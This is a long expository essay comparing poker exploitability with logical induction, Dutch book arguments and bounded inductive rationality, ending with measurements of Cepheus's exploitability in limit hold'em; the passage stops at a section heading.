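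Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets post the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. If you replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with zeros, so that even "1+1=2" had a price of zero until day 1,000,001, it would still be a logical inductor.

To see why, suppose that some trader exploits the altered market. Its orders may depend on old prices. For example, it might always buy a number of shares equal to the price of some sentence on day 1. It could therefore behave differently in the original market even after the first million days. To prevent this, the proof uses a copy of the trader that has the altered market's early prices written into its program as constants, and uses these in place of the real ones. From day 1,000,001 onwards, the copy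 places the same orders in the original market as the trader places in the altered one, at the same prices. Their total gains differ only by a fixed sum from the first million days, so the copy exploits the original market. This is impossible because the original is a logical inductor, so no trader can exploit the altered market.

A market with excellent prices for a million days fails the criterion if it then prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. So no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion.

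A record of poker hands is also limited evidence about a player, but an auditor can ask for the strategy and calculate whether it is exploitable. With a reasoner, even the source code may not be enough. A program could post a logical inductor's prices while running a second program one more step each day, and switch to 50 cents for every sentence if the second program ever stops. This market is a logical inductor if and only if the second program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever, so no algorithm can decide for every market, from its source code, whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues had to prove a theorem about their particular algorithm to show that it does.

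### No computable deadline

Each price in a logical inductor converges to a limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. For a provable sentence, the limit is one dollar. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out in general how long convergence takes.

Suppose that there were such a program. Given a sentence and a margin, it would name a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar, provided that the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

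- One search goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of the sentence.
- The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the deadline on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a missed deadline cannot. If it is not provable, its price converges to less than a dollar, so the price misses the deadline for a small enough margin. One search therefore always succeeds, and running both would decide whether any given sentence is provable. No algorithm can do this for a theory that can describe computer programs, so the program that computes deadlines cannot exist.

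This proof uses a property called non-dogmatism, which Garrabrant and colleagues also derive from the criterion. Non-dogmatism means that the limiting price of a sentence is above zero unless the sentence is disprovable, and below a dollar unless it is provable. Suppose the price of a sentence approaches zero although the sentence can't be disproved. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. Together the shares cost less than a dollar, but each is worth a dollar in a world where the sentence is true, and the proofs never rule out such a world. The trader's possible gain has no limit, so the trader exploits the market. Similarly, a trader can exploit the market by selling shares in an unprovable sentence whose price approaches a dollar.

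Under the regret-matching rule described earlier, the average regret after T rounds of poker self-play is at most a known constant divided by √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on exploitability, so a programmer can calculate in advance how many rounds are enough for any target.

If an efficient program writes down one new theorem each day, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n converges to a dollar as n grows, even if the theorem's shortest proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. Similarly, if every program on a list halts, the inductor comes to expect by day n that the nth program will halt. Both guarantees apply only once n is large enough, and the theorems give no figure for how large that is.

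Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how fast those prices converge, but they leave its size as an open problem. The running time of their algorithm is not well defined until someone chooses the order in which it lists traders and tries out fractions.

### Averages and limits

In a two-player zero-sum game, any mixture of one player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. If two strategies each secure the value of the game against every opponent, then so does tossing a coin to choose between them. In the poker game with a jack, a queen and a king, the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. One never bluffs with the jack, and another bluffs with it a third of the time. If the player tosses a coin to choose between them, they bluff with the jack a sixth of the time, which is also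 an equilibrium strategy.

The average of two logical inductors, by contrast, can be exploitable. Let market A be any logical inductor. For each day, take a sentence that is true if and only if market A prices it below 50 cents on that day. Market A's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents, just as the prices of the self-referring sentences described earlier converged to 80. Suppose market B uses the usual algorithm but gives its traders much more time, enough to work out market A's prices. Market B's traders include all the efficient ones, so it is a logical inductor too. They can also calculate whether each sentence is true, so market B's prices approach a dollar for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

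The average of the two markets prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25. An efficient trader cannot work out on its own which sentences are true, but it can tell from these prices. It buys the true sentences at 75 cents, sells the false ones at 25, and makes about 25 cents each time. If it waits for the proofs to settle one sentence before it bets on another, it never risks much more than 75 cents. So it exploits the average, although no efficient trader exploits market A or market B.

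A reasoner who averages the views of two unexploitable advisers may therefore be exploitable. The example depends on one adviser being far more powerful than the other. It does not show what happens if both are equally powerful and the traders in each market can see the other market's prices.

Limits also behave differently. In a game, a small change in a strategy's probabilities changes its exploitability only slightly. Playing rock, paper and scissors 40%, 30% and 30% of the time has an exploitability of 0.1, and moving to 34%, 33% and 33% reduces it to 0.01. If a sequence of strategies approaches a limit and their exploitability shrinks to zero, the limit's exploitability is exactly zero. A programmer can therefore treat self-play as a way to approach an ideal strategy, and stop when the result is close enough.

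The same does not hold for a logical inductor's limiting prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices are fully coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms and respect every logical consequence of the theory. But a reasoner who posted them every day from the start would not be a logical inductor. No program could post them, because they are uncomputable, but *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows, by an argument that does not depend on computability, that a trader could exploit any prices that never change.

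The argument uses a tree of sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. Stage m has 2^m sentences, and the theory proves that exactly one of them is true. Their prices must add up to a dollar, because otherwise a trader could make a riskless profit. So at least one sentence at stage m costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. At stage 10, for example, there are 1,024 sentences, and the cheapest costs less than a tenth of a cent.

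The trader goes through the tree one sentence at a time. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and is never more than a dollar down. When it reaches the cheapest sentence at stage 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, each worth $1 in any world where that sentence is true. At stage 20 the figure is over a million dollars. The possible gain has no limit, so the trader exploits the market. An actual logical inductor's prices are still changing, so the trader cannot count on getting its dollar back.

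A reader corrected a detail of the essay's tree in a comment. The tree was built from statements about the consistency of arithmetic, but some of these imply others, so not every branch describes a possible world. A tree of suitable self-referring sentences avoids the problem.

Calling this exploitation is odd, because in any one world the trader is a dollar down on most days and only occasionally holds many shares that would be valuable there. It sells them the next day for the dollar it paid. The essay concludes that the criterion may be too strong and suggests two ways to relax it. One would ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's worth to grow towards infinity and stay high, not just to reach ever higher peaks.

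The same commenter sketched an argument that constant prices would also fail the relaxed test about lasting growth. A trader can buy shares in longer and longer conjunctions, "A and B and C and …", choosing each new part so that the price at least halves. It spends 50 cents on the first conjunction, 25 cents on the next, and so on, getting at least one share each time. If all the parts are true, it ends up with infinitely many winning shares for a total of one dollar, without ever having to sell any.

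In poker, a player can directly play the strategy that learning would eventually lead to. The logical induction criterion also constrains how prices move on their way to the limit, so adopting the right final opinions is not enough to satisfy it.

### How much freedom the criterion leaves

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected result, even when the strategies differ. Logical inductors over the same theory, by contrast, can permanently differ in their prices for sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves. Their prices must converge to a dollar for provable sentences and to zero for disprovable ones.

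Any prices that meet the criterion can arise in a market that includes every efficient trader. To show this, let each efficient trader trade at those prices with a fixed budget. Each can gain only a limited amount, so we can give them weights small enough to keep their combined gain limited too. Then add one more trader, who always takes the opposite side of their combined order, so that purchases and sales balance at those prices. The extra trader loses whatever the others gain, and since that amount is limited, a finite budget will keep it trading forever. At exploitable prices it would eventually go bankrupt.

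So every logical inductor has the same prices as some market in which all the efficient traders take part. Logical inductors differ in how much weight each trader has and in what the extra trader does, and the extra trader can be very opinionated. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove the claim that it contains no contradiction. Suppose we add to the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues a trader that buys shares in this claim whenever the price is below 90 cents. In worlds where the claim is true, the other traders lose 10 cents on every share they sell at 90 cents. Together they can never be more than $2 down, so they can sell only a few dozen shares. If the extra trader has enough money to buy all of these, the price stays at about 90 cents or higher permanently. With enough money, a trader that instead sold whenever the price was above 10 cents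 would keep it at 10 cents or lower, and both markets would be logical inductors.

### The dispute over asymptotic guarantees

The most common criticism of logical induction is that its guarantees are asymptotic: they only describe what happens in the long run. Such guarantees are encouraging if methods that work in the long run usually also work in a reasonable time, but critics argue that the uncomputable deadline gives us reason to doubt this here. They compare the algorithm to an exponential-time method for a problem known to have no fast solution, which nobody would take as a sign that a practical method was near. The obstacle is worse for logical induction, because no computable amount of time is enough in general.

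Garrabrant and colleagues agree with the critics on the facts, writing that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly objects that the theory offers no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, the later market-based proposal, has a similar limitation, since its inexploitability theorem shows that each trader's winnings stay bounded but not when the trader stops winning.

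Defenders reply that much respectable theory is asymptotic. Complexity theory is mostly about how running times grow, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on Bayesian predictions also gives no rate of convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, but its basic idea, to consult many experts and reward the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. Some delay is also unavoidable for any learner. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no method can tell them apart on day 1,000.

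These comparisons are partly fair. Many central results of statistical learning theory specify how much data is enough, and logical induction lacks such results. All learners are slow to detect some patterns, but that doesn't explain why we should trust a logical inductor's probabilities today.

A better reply is that the algorithm limits how much the reasoner can lose in total, even though it cannot say when the losses will occur. The earlier limit of about $98,000 for the tenth trader with a budget of $5 came from dividing $3 by that trader's weight in TradingFirm. The same calculation works for every trader *k* and budget *b*:

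gain of trader *k* with budget *b* < 3 × 2^(k+b)

With a $1 budget, the tenth trader has a limit of 3 × 2^11, or $6,144. The limit covers trades from day 10, when the trader joins, and holds in every world that the proofs have not ruled out. If the trader never risks as much as $1, Budgeter leaves its trades unchanged, so the limit applies to them directly.

This limits how many mistakes of a given kind the reasoner can make. Suppose the tenth trader looks for a certain type of theorem, buys one share whenever the price is 50 cents or less, and waits for the proof before buying again. It makes at least 50 cents each time, so it can succeed at most 12,287 times. After that, the reasoner will never again offer it a share in such a theorem for 50 cents or less. The mistakes might all happen in the first century or be spread over billions of years. Learning theorists call this guarantee a mistake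 bound, and it resembles the guarantee on a Bayesian reasoner's score described earlier.

We can compute the number of mistakes but not a deadline, because the trader profits only when a proof appears. Until then its money is tied up, and no program can determine in general how long the wait will be, or whether a proof exists.

The limit is specific to the algorithm and does not follow from the criterion. If we replace the algorithm's first million days of prices with zeros, it remains a logical inductor, but the tenth trader may have made far more than $6,144 by the time the sensible prices start. So meeting the criterion does not guarantee that a reasoner's losses stay below any particular amount.

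The limit also doubles with each place in the list. For the 1,000th trader with a budget of $1, it is a number with 302 digits. No limit can be the same for all traders, though one would be far more useful. For example, ten consecutive digits of π, too far out for the reasoner to compute, have ten billion possible values, and the reasoner will sensibly price each at about a ten-billionth of a dollar. But somewhere in the list is a trader with the right ten digits written into its program. It can buy the right shares without computing the digits, and could turn one dollar into ten billion. Another trader has the right twenty digits, and so on without end. Losing to these traders is not a sign of bad reasoning, because they did not work out the digits.

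For this reason, defenders suggest ranking the traders by simplicity, with the shortest programs first. We most want a reasoner to notice patterns that a short program can describe, and a trader that contains many memorised digits would come late. But Garrabrant and colleagues use weights that halve with each place in the list, so the limits are very high even in this order. The 1,000th program is only nine bits long, but its weight has been halved about 1,000 times. Weights that halved with each extra bit of program would give much lower limits. Each memorised digit takes about 3.3 bits, so it would raise the limit tenfold, which is also how much more the trader can win by knowing the digit.

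### A guarantee at every moment

A more recent theory limits one kind of error at every finite time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that faces one decision after another. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can consult a list of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward.

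Their standard of rationality has two parts. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis falls further and further short of its predictions in those tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that this is also a long-run standard. They argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. A rational agent must eventually treat the remote binary digits of π as coin tosses, but not necessarily from the start.

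Their algorithm nonetheless guarantees a limit on the agent's total overestimation up to any round. It holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. Because no hypothesis can go into debt, the total of the winning bids can exceed the total reward by at most the allowances paid so far. That excess is the agent's total overestimation.

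In their example, hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round *n*. The allowances for all hypotheses add up to about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds. Anyone can therefore calculate in advance that the agent's estimates will be too high by at most 0.0123 per round on average over those rounds, and by at most about 0.00002 over a million rounds.

The guarantee against overestimation does not ensure that the agent finds good options quickly, since an agent can avoid overestimation by always expecting zero reward. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises and delivers a reward of 0.5 every time, hypothesis 10 recommends an option that gives 0.9, and no other hypothesis bids more than 0.5. Hypothesis 10 can win the auction only when it has saved more than 0.5 from its allowance. With the example allowance, this takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. If the allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead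 of 1/n, the wait falls to about 660 rounds, but the guarantee on overestimation becomes much weaker, at about 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds. The designer has to choose between estimates that are reliable early and an agent that discovers better options early.

The algorithm also needs far less computation than a logical inductor, because an auction does not require a search for balancing prices. It takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses it consults, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable.

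Their standard does not make an agent unexploitable in the poker sense. They prove that when two such agents play each other, each gets at least what it could secure with a single fixed move. In rock-paper-scissors that is no protection, because any fixed move can lose every time. They also prove that two such agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives both more than this minimum. So both agents could count as rational even if one won about nine games in ten and the other only one, whereas an equilibrium player would break even on average.

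The difference arises because the standard never requires an agent to randomise or to minimise regret, the two ingredients of unexploitable poker. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately left these out because some environments, unlike a deck of cards, predict the agent's behaviour and react to it. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to choose the first option. An agent that always takes the first option receives 0.75 but would have received 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret, because both options then give 0.25. Minimising regret here reduces the agent's reward by two thirds.

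## Is losing bets the fault itself or a sign of bad reasoning?

Poker players play for chips, so losing chips to a best response is itself a fault in a strategy, but people do not usually hold beliefs in order to win bets. If a bookie can make money from someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, most philosophers regard the loss as a symptom of a problem with the beliefs, though they disagree about what that problem is. Beliefs can also be faulty without leading to such losses.

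### The argument step by step

Frank Ramsey gave the argument in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He mentioned the bookie only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the later confusion about what he meant to this. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, divides the usual version into four premises:

1. A person's degrees of belief match the prices at which they would buy or sell bets.
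2. If those prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
3. If such a set exists, a bookie could inflict a sure loss on the person.
4. Anyone open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

Premise 2 is a theorem. Suppose someone will buy or sell election tickets that each pay a dollar if correct. They price a ticket on Labour winning at 30 cents, one on the Conservatives winning at 40 cents, and one on either party winning at 80 cents. A bookie sells them the combined ticket for 80 cents and buys the two single tickets from them for a total of 70 cents. This loses them 10 cents whatever the result. If either party wins, they collect a dollar on the combined ticket and pay out a dollar on a single one. If neither wins, no ticket pays.

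Hájek adds that the argument needs a converse theorem showing that prices that obey the axioms never allow a Dutch book. Kemeny and Lehman proved this independently in 1955. Without it, the argument would be no better than objecting to breaking the axioms because everyone who breaks them will eventually die, which is also true of everyone who obeys them.

Even with both theorems, the argument seems to show only that incoherent beliefs are imprudent. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates probability theory. Violating it would then be very imprudent, but the threat would not make the beliefs themselves any worse.

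### Refusing the bets

The obvious objection is that people can decline to bet, especially if they see a Dutch book coming. They may also have good reasons to bet at odds that don't match their beliefs. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at terrible odds to get it.

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an essay on a forum about rationality, suggests treating the bets as stand-ins for decisions that nobody can avoid. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella has in effect bet on dry weather, even if they object to gambling. This answers the objection, but everyday decisions don't usually come in combinations that guarantee a loss. The person without the umbrella suffers only if it rains. Incoherent beliefs may lead to worse decisions on the whole, but that is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

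A related objection is that there may be no clever bookie. Hájek compares the Dutch book argument to a warning that visitors to Venice might die a painful death there. Staying away avoids this risk, but that is a reason to stay away only if the risk is substantial. Most people rightly believe that no one nearby is trying to make a Dutch book against them, and a theory of probability should not require them to believe otherwise.

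Defenders can reply that the bookie's existence and intentions are irrelevant. As Hájek notes, a fool or a kindly benefactor could sell someone a losing combination by accident. The bookie is then a way to test prices, much as the best response is a way to test poker strategies. Researchers can calculate a program's exploitability even if no one plays the best response against it. But a poker program is built for a contest in which a real opponent may come close to that best response, and a person with opinions about the weather is not in such a contest.

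Hájek points out that incoherent prices allow sure gains as well as sure losses. Suppose someone values a $1 ticket on rain and a $1 ticket on no rain at 60 cents each. They would be willing to sell both for $1.20, and since only one ticket can pay out, they would gain 20 cents whatever the weather. If a possible sure loss counts against the prices, it seems a possible sure gain should count in their favour.

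His solution is to consider bets that people find better than fair as well as exactly fair. Someone who gives rain a 50% chance would sell both tickets at 60 cents and make the same 20 cents. A coherent person can therefore profit from a customer who overpays, but would never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose if each bet had to be fair or better by their own probabilities. Incoherence makes such a loss possible and brings no compensating advantage.

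### Two prices for the same thing

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt hold that the bookie merely illustrates an inconsistency. In the election example, the combined ticket pays the same as the two single tickets together, but the person values these payoffs at 80 cents under one description and 70 cents under another. Ramsey called it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are presented, and Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

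This reading handles all three objections. The two valuations conflict even if the person never bets or no bookie exists, and a sure gain would expose the same conflict as a sure loss.

People can reasonably value a set of bets differently from the sum of its parts. If a bus ticket costs two dollars, a bet that pays one dollar may be nearly worthless to a stranded traveller, while two such bets together are worth a lot. Defenders of the Dutch book argument can avoid this problem by measuring payoffs in units of value instead of money, but then they need an account of value that does not already assume the probability axioms.

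It is also unclear whether failing to recognise two descriptions as equivalent is inconsistent. Hájek asks whether it might instead be a failure to know all of logic. Someone who gives 10% probability to a claim about a remote digit of π has left a calculation undone rather than contradicted themselves. This matters for logical induction, which is designed for reasoners who have not finished such calculations.

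In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen objects to Skyrms and Armendt's view that the fault is an inconsistency in what a person values. He imagines a being that has beliefs but no preferences, and is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". Its beliefs are clearly flawed, but the flaw can't be an inconsistency in what it values, because it doesn't value anything.

Christensen keeps the Dutch book but changes how beliefs connect to bets. A belief held with two-thirds confidence "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of two to one. The believer may have excellent reasons not to take the bet but should, other things being equal, judge it fair. A set of odds is defective if someone could work out how to inflict a sure loss at those odds without knowing anything about the world, and a single set of beliefs that sanctions defective odds is defective too.

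He does not present this as a conclusive proof. Susan Vineberg objects that "sanctions as fair" is vague, and that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. Whoever is right, money matters much less here than in poker. A person can have the fault in full without ever betting, while a poker strategy has the corresponding fault only if it gives away chips.

### Losses spread over time

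Logical induction needs more than the classical argument, because its traders may buy on one day and sell on another. Suppose you had porridge this morning and pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you did. A year later you have forgotten what you ate and sell the ticket back for 30 cents. You have lost 65 cents whether or not you had porridge, and you could have predicted this from the start. The philosopher W. J. Talbott used an example like this to show that everyone is open to such losses, and forgetting a breakfast hardly seems irrational.

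Christensen compares these cases to a married couple who disagree about the weather. A bookie can drain their joint account by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other at a higher price, even though both may be reasonable. He thinks a person's earlier and later opinions need not agree any more than a husband's and wife's do.

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In computer science, a Byzantine failure occurs when part of a system produces arbitrary values and nothing corrects them. Miller argues that ordinary Dutch books, losses over time and disagreements between equally competent people all require a failure of this kind, so there is no principled reason to demand that ideal reasoners avoid only ordinary Dutch books. But he denies that ideal reasoners set the norm for humans.

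Logical induction largely avoids this dispute because it counts only unlimited losses as exploitation. An isolated lapse, such as the forgotten porridge that costs 65 cents once, doesn't count. Ordinary forgetfulness is a poor excuse for repeating the same mistake without limit.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book, an endless series of bets that together guarantee a loss. They imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others, yet taking them all leaves her much worse off.

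This doesn't carry over directly to logical induction. Eve is better off after every finite number of pieces, and her trouble arises only from the completed infinite series. But when a trader exploits a reasoner, by some particular day the reasoner has lost more than a thousand dollars in some world that the proofs have not ruled out, and by another day more than a million.

### Coherent and wrong

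Someone who gives 99% to rain and 1% to no rain is safe from Dutch books, even if the day turns out dry. A bookie who knows it will stay dry can charge them 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and keep the money. But the bookie would have lost money if it had rained, and a Dutch book must guarantee the bettor a loss whatever happens. Likewise, confidence in any other falsehood that logic alone does not rule out does not by itself expose someone to a Dutch book.

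Hájek describes a game, based on work by de Finetti and Teddy Seidenfeld, that shows this limitation. An agent announces probabilities, and an opponent called the Dutchman chooses bets at the corresponding prices. The agent's score is the highest payoff it could get from those bets under any outcome. The Dutchman can always hold the score to zero by betting nothing, and can push it below zero only if the probabilities are incoherent. Every coherent set of probabilities is therefore an optimal strategy, with zero exploitability. A 99% forecast of rain does as well as a 1% forecast, because the actual weather doesn't affect the score.

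Exploitability has a similar limitation in rock-paper-scissors, since it measures how much a player could lose but not how much they fail to win. Someone who throws each shape at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always throws rock. A player who noticed that habit and switched to paper would win every game.

Logical induction requires more than coherence. Suppose a new mathematical sentence arrives each day, and the sentences are provable on odd days and disprovable on even days. Until a proof is available, a bookie cannot make a Dutch book against a reasoner who always prices the sentence and its negation at 50 cents each. But a trader who has noticed the alternation can buy the sentence on odd days and sell it on even days, making 50 cents each time. If the proofs keep arriving, the trader's gains grow without limit. A logical inductor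 must prevent this, so it has to learn the pattern.

A rock-paper-scissors player doesn't have to learn the opponent's habits to be unexploitable. If the opponent throws rock too often, a player who ignores this misses an opportunity, but the opponent can't use the habit to win. In logical induction, the pattern is in the mathematics, and any trader who spots it can use it against a reasoner who hasn't, so the reasoner must learn it to avoid exploitation. This requirement to learn is much closer to what we want from good beliefs, and poker's standard doesn't include it.

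Unexploitable beliefs can still be inaccurate. The logical inductor in the earlier example forever prices the claim that arithmetic is consistent at 10 cents or less. If arithmetic is consistent, that inductor always remains at least 90% confident of a falsehood. Forecasters can also pass statistical tests while knowing nothing about the weather, which is another reason not to infer knowledge from safety against exploitation.

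### Scoring beliefs by their truth

If accuracy is the aim, a standard for beliefs could measure it directly. Joyce (1998) takes this approach in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. He regards the Dutch book argument as a lesson in prudence and wants to show that incoherent beliefs are worse as representations of the world.

He starts from a game devised by de Finetti and Leonard Savage. A miser receives a dollar for stating probabilities for a claim and its negation, and must later pay a penalty that depends on which is true. The penalty is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the miser states 0.6 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation, the penalties are:

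- if the claim is true: ½ × [(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.2)²] = 0.10, or 10 cents
- if the claim is false: ½ × [(0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.2)²] = 0.50, or 50 cents

Stating probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost 9 or 49 cents, a cent less either way. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller penalty in every possible world.

Joyce then argues without money. If the penalty measures inaccuracy itself, everyone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to avoid incoherent ones, even if they never bet. This makes belief more like poker in one respect, because a bad score is now a failure at the goal, as losing chips is in poker. But Joyce compares a person's beliefs with others they could have held, and no opponent has to profit from the mistake.

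The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we use the plain distance instead of its square, 0.6 and 0.2 have the same penalties as 0.7 and 0.3, and no coherent probabilities do better in both cases. Plain distance also rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% confident of a claim expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. With squared distance, the expected penalty is lower for saying 70% (0.21) than for saying 100% (0.30).

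Joyce therefore has to argue that reasonable measures of accuracy meet certain conditions, and his conclusion is only as secure as those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers making such arguments now most commonly assume strictly proper scoring rules. Under these rules, people with coherent probabilities always expect their own probabilities to score better than any others.

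Two people can also be equally immune to a Dutch book but differ in accuracy. If the day turns out dry, someone who gave 99% to rain and 1% to no rain incurs a penalty of about 0.98, while someone who gave 60% and 40% incurs 0.36. But an incoherent person can score better than a coherent one. If the claim in the miser's game is true, the incoherent 0.6 and 0.2 incur a penalty of 0.10, while the coherent 0.01 and 0.99 incur 0.98. Joyce's theorem guarantees that for any incoherent beliefs, some coherent beliefs are more accurate whichever way things turn out, but a particular coherent person may not hold them.

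### Does poker train good judgement?

Poker might still support good reasoning by training the people who play it. Some trading firms use it to teach decisions under uncertainty, and Harvard Extension School's course *Analytical Reasoning Through Poker* uses it to teach probability, decision theory and game theory. In the essay mentioned earlier, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who helped train interns at the trading firm Jane Street, argues against this use of poker. He prefers Figgie, a card game Jane Street invented for its interns, in which players trade cards with one another without knowing which suit will pay out at the end.

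His main complaint is the lack of feedback, since players usually fold without showing their cards. He estimates that the table sees about two players' cards per hour, based on 30 hands an hour with 5% of them reaching a showdown. In Figgie, all players show their cards after each round, so a player gets about 36 chances an hour to check how someone else was thinking.

He also objects that poker takes too long to learn (500 to 1,000 hours, by common estimates) and that good players spend most of that time waiting because they fold about three quarters of their hands. The stakes can grow several hundredfold within one hand, so beginners have to manage fear while still learning to reason.

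Advanced poker players mix bluffs with strong hands so that opponents cannot read their bets. Rheingans-Yoo also objects that this has no natural equivalent in quantitative trading, where he hopes nobody has reason to hide their worst trades among their best. A former professional player who otherwise defended poker made a similar point in reply, writing that the reasons for randomising apply in far fewer situations than people realise. Mixing bluffs with strong hands makes a poker player hard to exploit, but it may be one of the least useful poker habits to apply elsewhere.

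The same player argued that several of the supposed defects are useful. Life, like poker, gives slow and ambiguous feedback, and poker teaches people to separate a bad decision from bad luck and to act sensibly when bored or afraid. But after thousands of hours of play, he found that lessons from poker rarely helped him elsewhere. Other readers doubted that either game teaches general reasoning, much of which, such as working out why a car won't start, involves no opponent. One reader credited his good judgement to months of predicting news stories and checking where he had gone wrong.

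All of this is testimony from players and teachers, and neither side measured whether poker or Figgie improves anyone's judgement. Rheingans-Yoo also had a stake in the comparison, since he had taught Figgie for years and won the firm's championship in 2021. But he changed his mind on one point after a reader suggested that the most interesting lessons in poker come from studying other players and exploiting their mistakes rather than memorising equilibrium strategy. He strongly agreed, and said he had spent far too much time trying to play closer to equilibrium.

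He had come to this view through conversations with Max Chiswick, a former professional who had played more than ten million hands online. In 2024 the two taught AI Poker Camp, a course on programming computers to play poker and other games. They moved on from Nash equilibrium as early as they could. In one exercise, students had to write a rock-paper-scissors program that wins as much as possible from opponents who are not quite random. The unexploitable program, which throws each shape a third of the time, would win nothing.

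## What measured exploitability shows in poker

Researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable some poker programs are, and can put bounds on the figure for others. These measurements test the first step of the analogy, the claim that programs that minimise their worst-case loss came to play very well. They also show what happened when a program minimised this loss in a simplified model of poker and then played the real game.

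### Solving limit hold'em

A player of heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, can face 3.19 × 10^14 different decision points. Merging those that differ only by a symmetry, such as swapping hearts for spades, leaves 1.38 × 10^13. Bowling and colleagues had to store probabilities and running totals of regret for all of these. The data would have taken up 262 terabytes, but they compressed it to under 11. They ran 1,579 rounds of self-play in 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, which would have taken a single core about 900 years.

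The resulting program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Regret minimisation guarantees only that the average strategy from self-play approaches equilibrium, but the latest strategy was less exploitable than the average, so Bowling and colleagues used it instead.

They call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. They imagine an opponent who plays the best response to Cepheus without a single mistake, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

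200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

Because of luck, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. One time in twenty, luck will move the average by at least 1.64 standard deviations in Cepheus's favour:

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb/g

A strategy with an exploitability below this threshold therefore has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead of its worst-case opponent after a lifetime of play. Cepheus only just meets the threshold, which depends on how fast people play and how much luck poker involves. For a machine that played 100 times as many hands, the threshold would be about 0.1 mbb/g, and Cepheus would not meet it.

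To measure exploitability, researchers hold the program's strategy fixed and work backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decision points, they calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and choose the action that wins the opponent the most on average. This requires the complete tree of possible games, the exact payoff at the end of every branch, and the program's probability for every action. Even with this information, most researchers thought the calculation was impossible for limit hold'em until 2011, when Michael Johanson and colleagues found a much faster method.

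Someone testing a person's beliefs about next year's election has nothing like this to work with, because nobody can list everything that might happen, and the person probably has no settled probability for most of it.

### Does low exploitability win matches?

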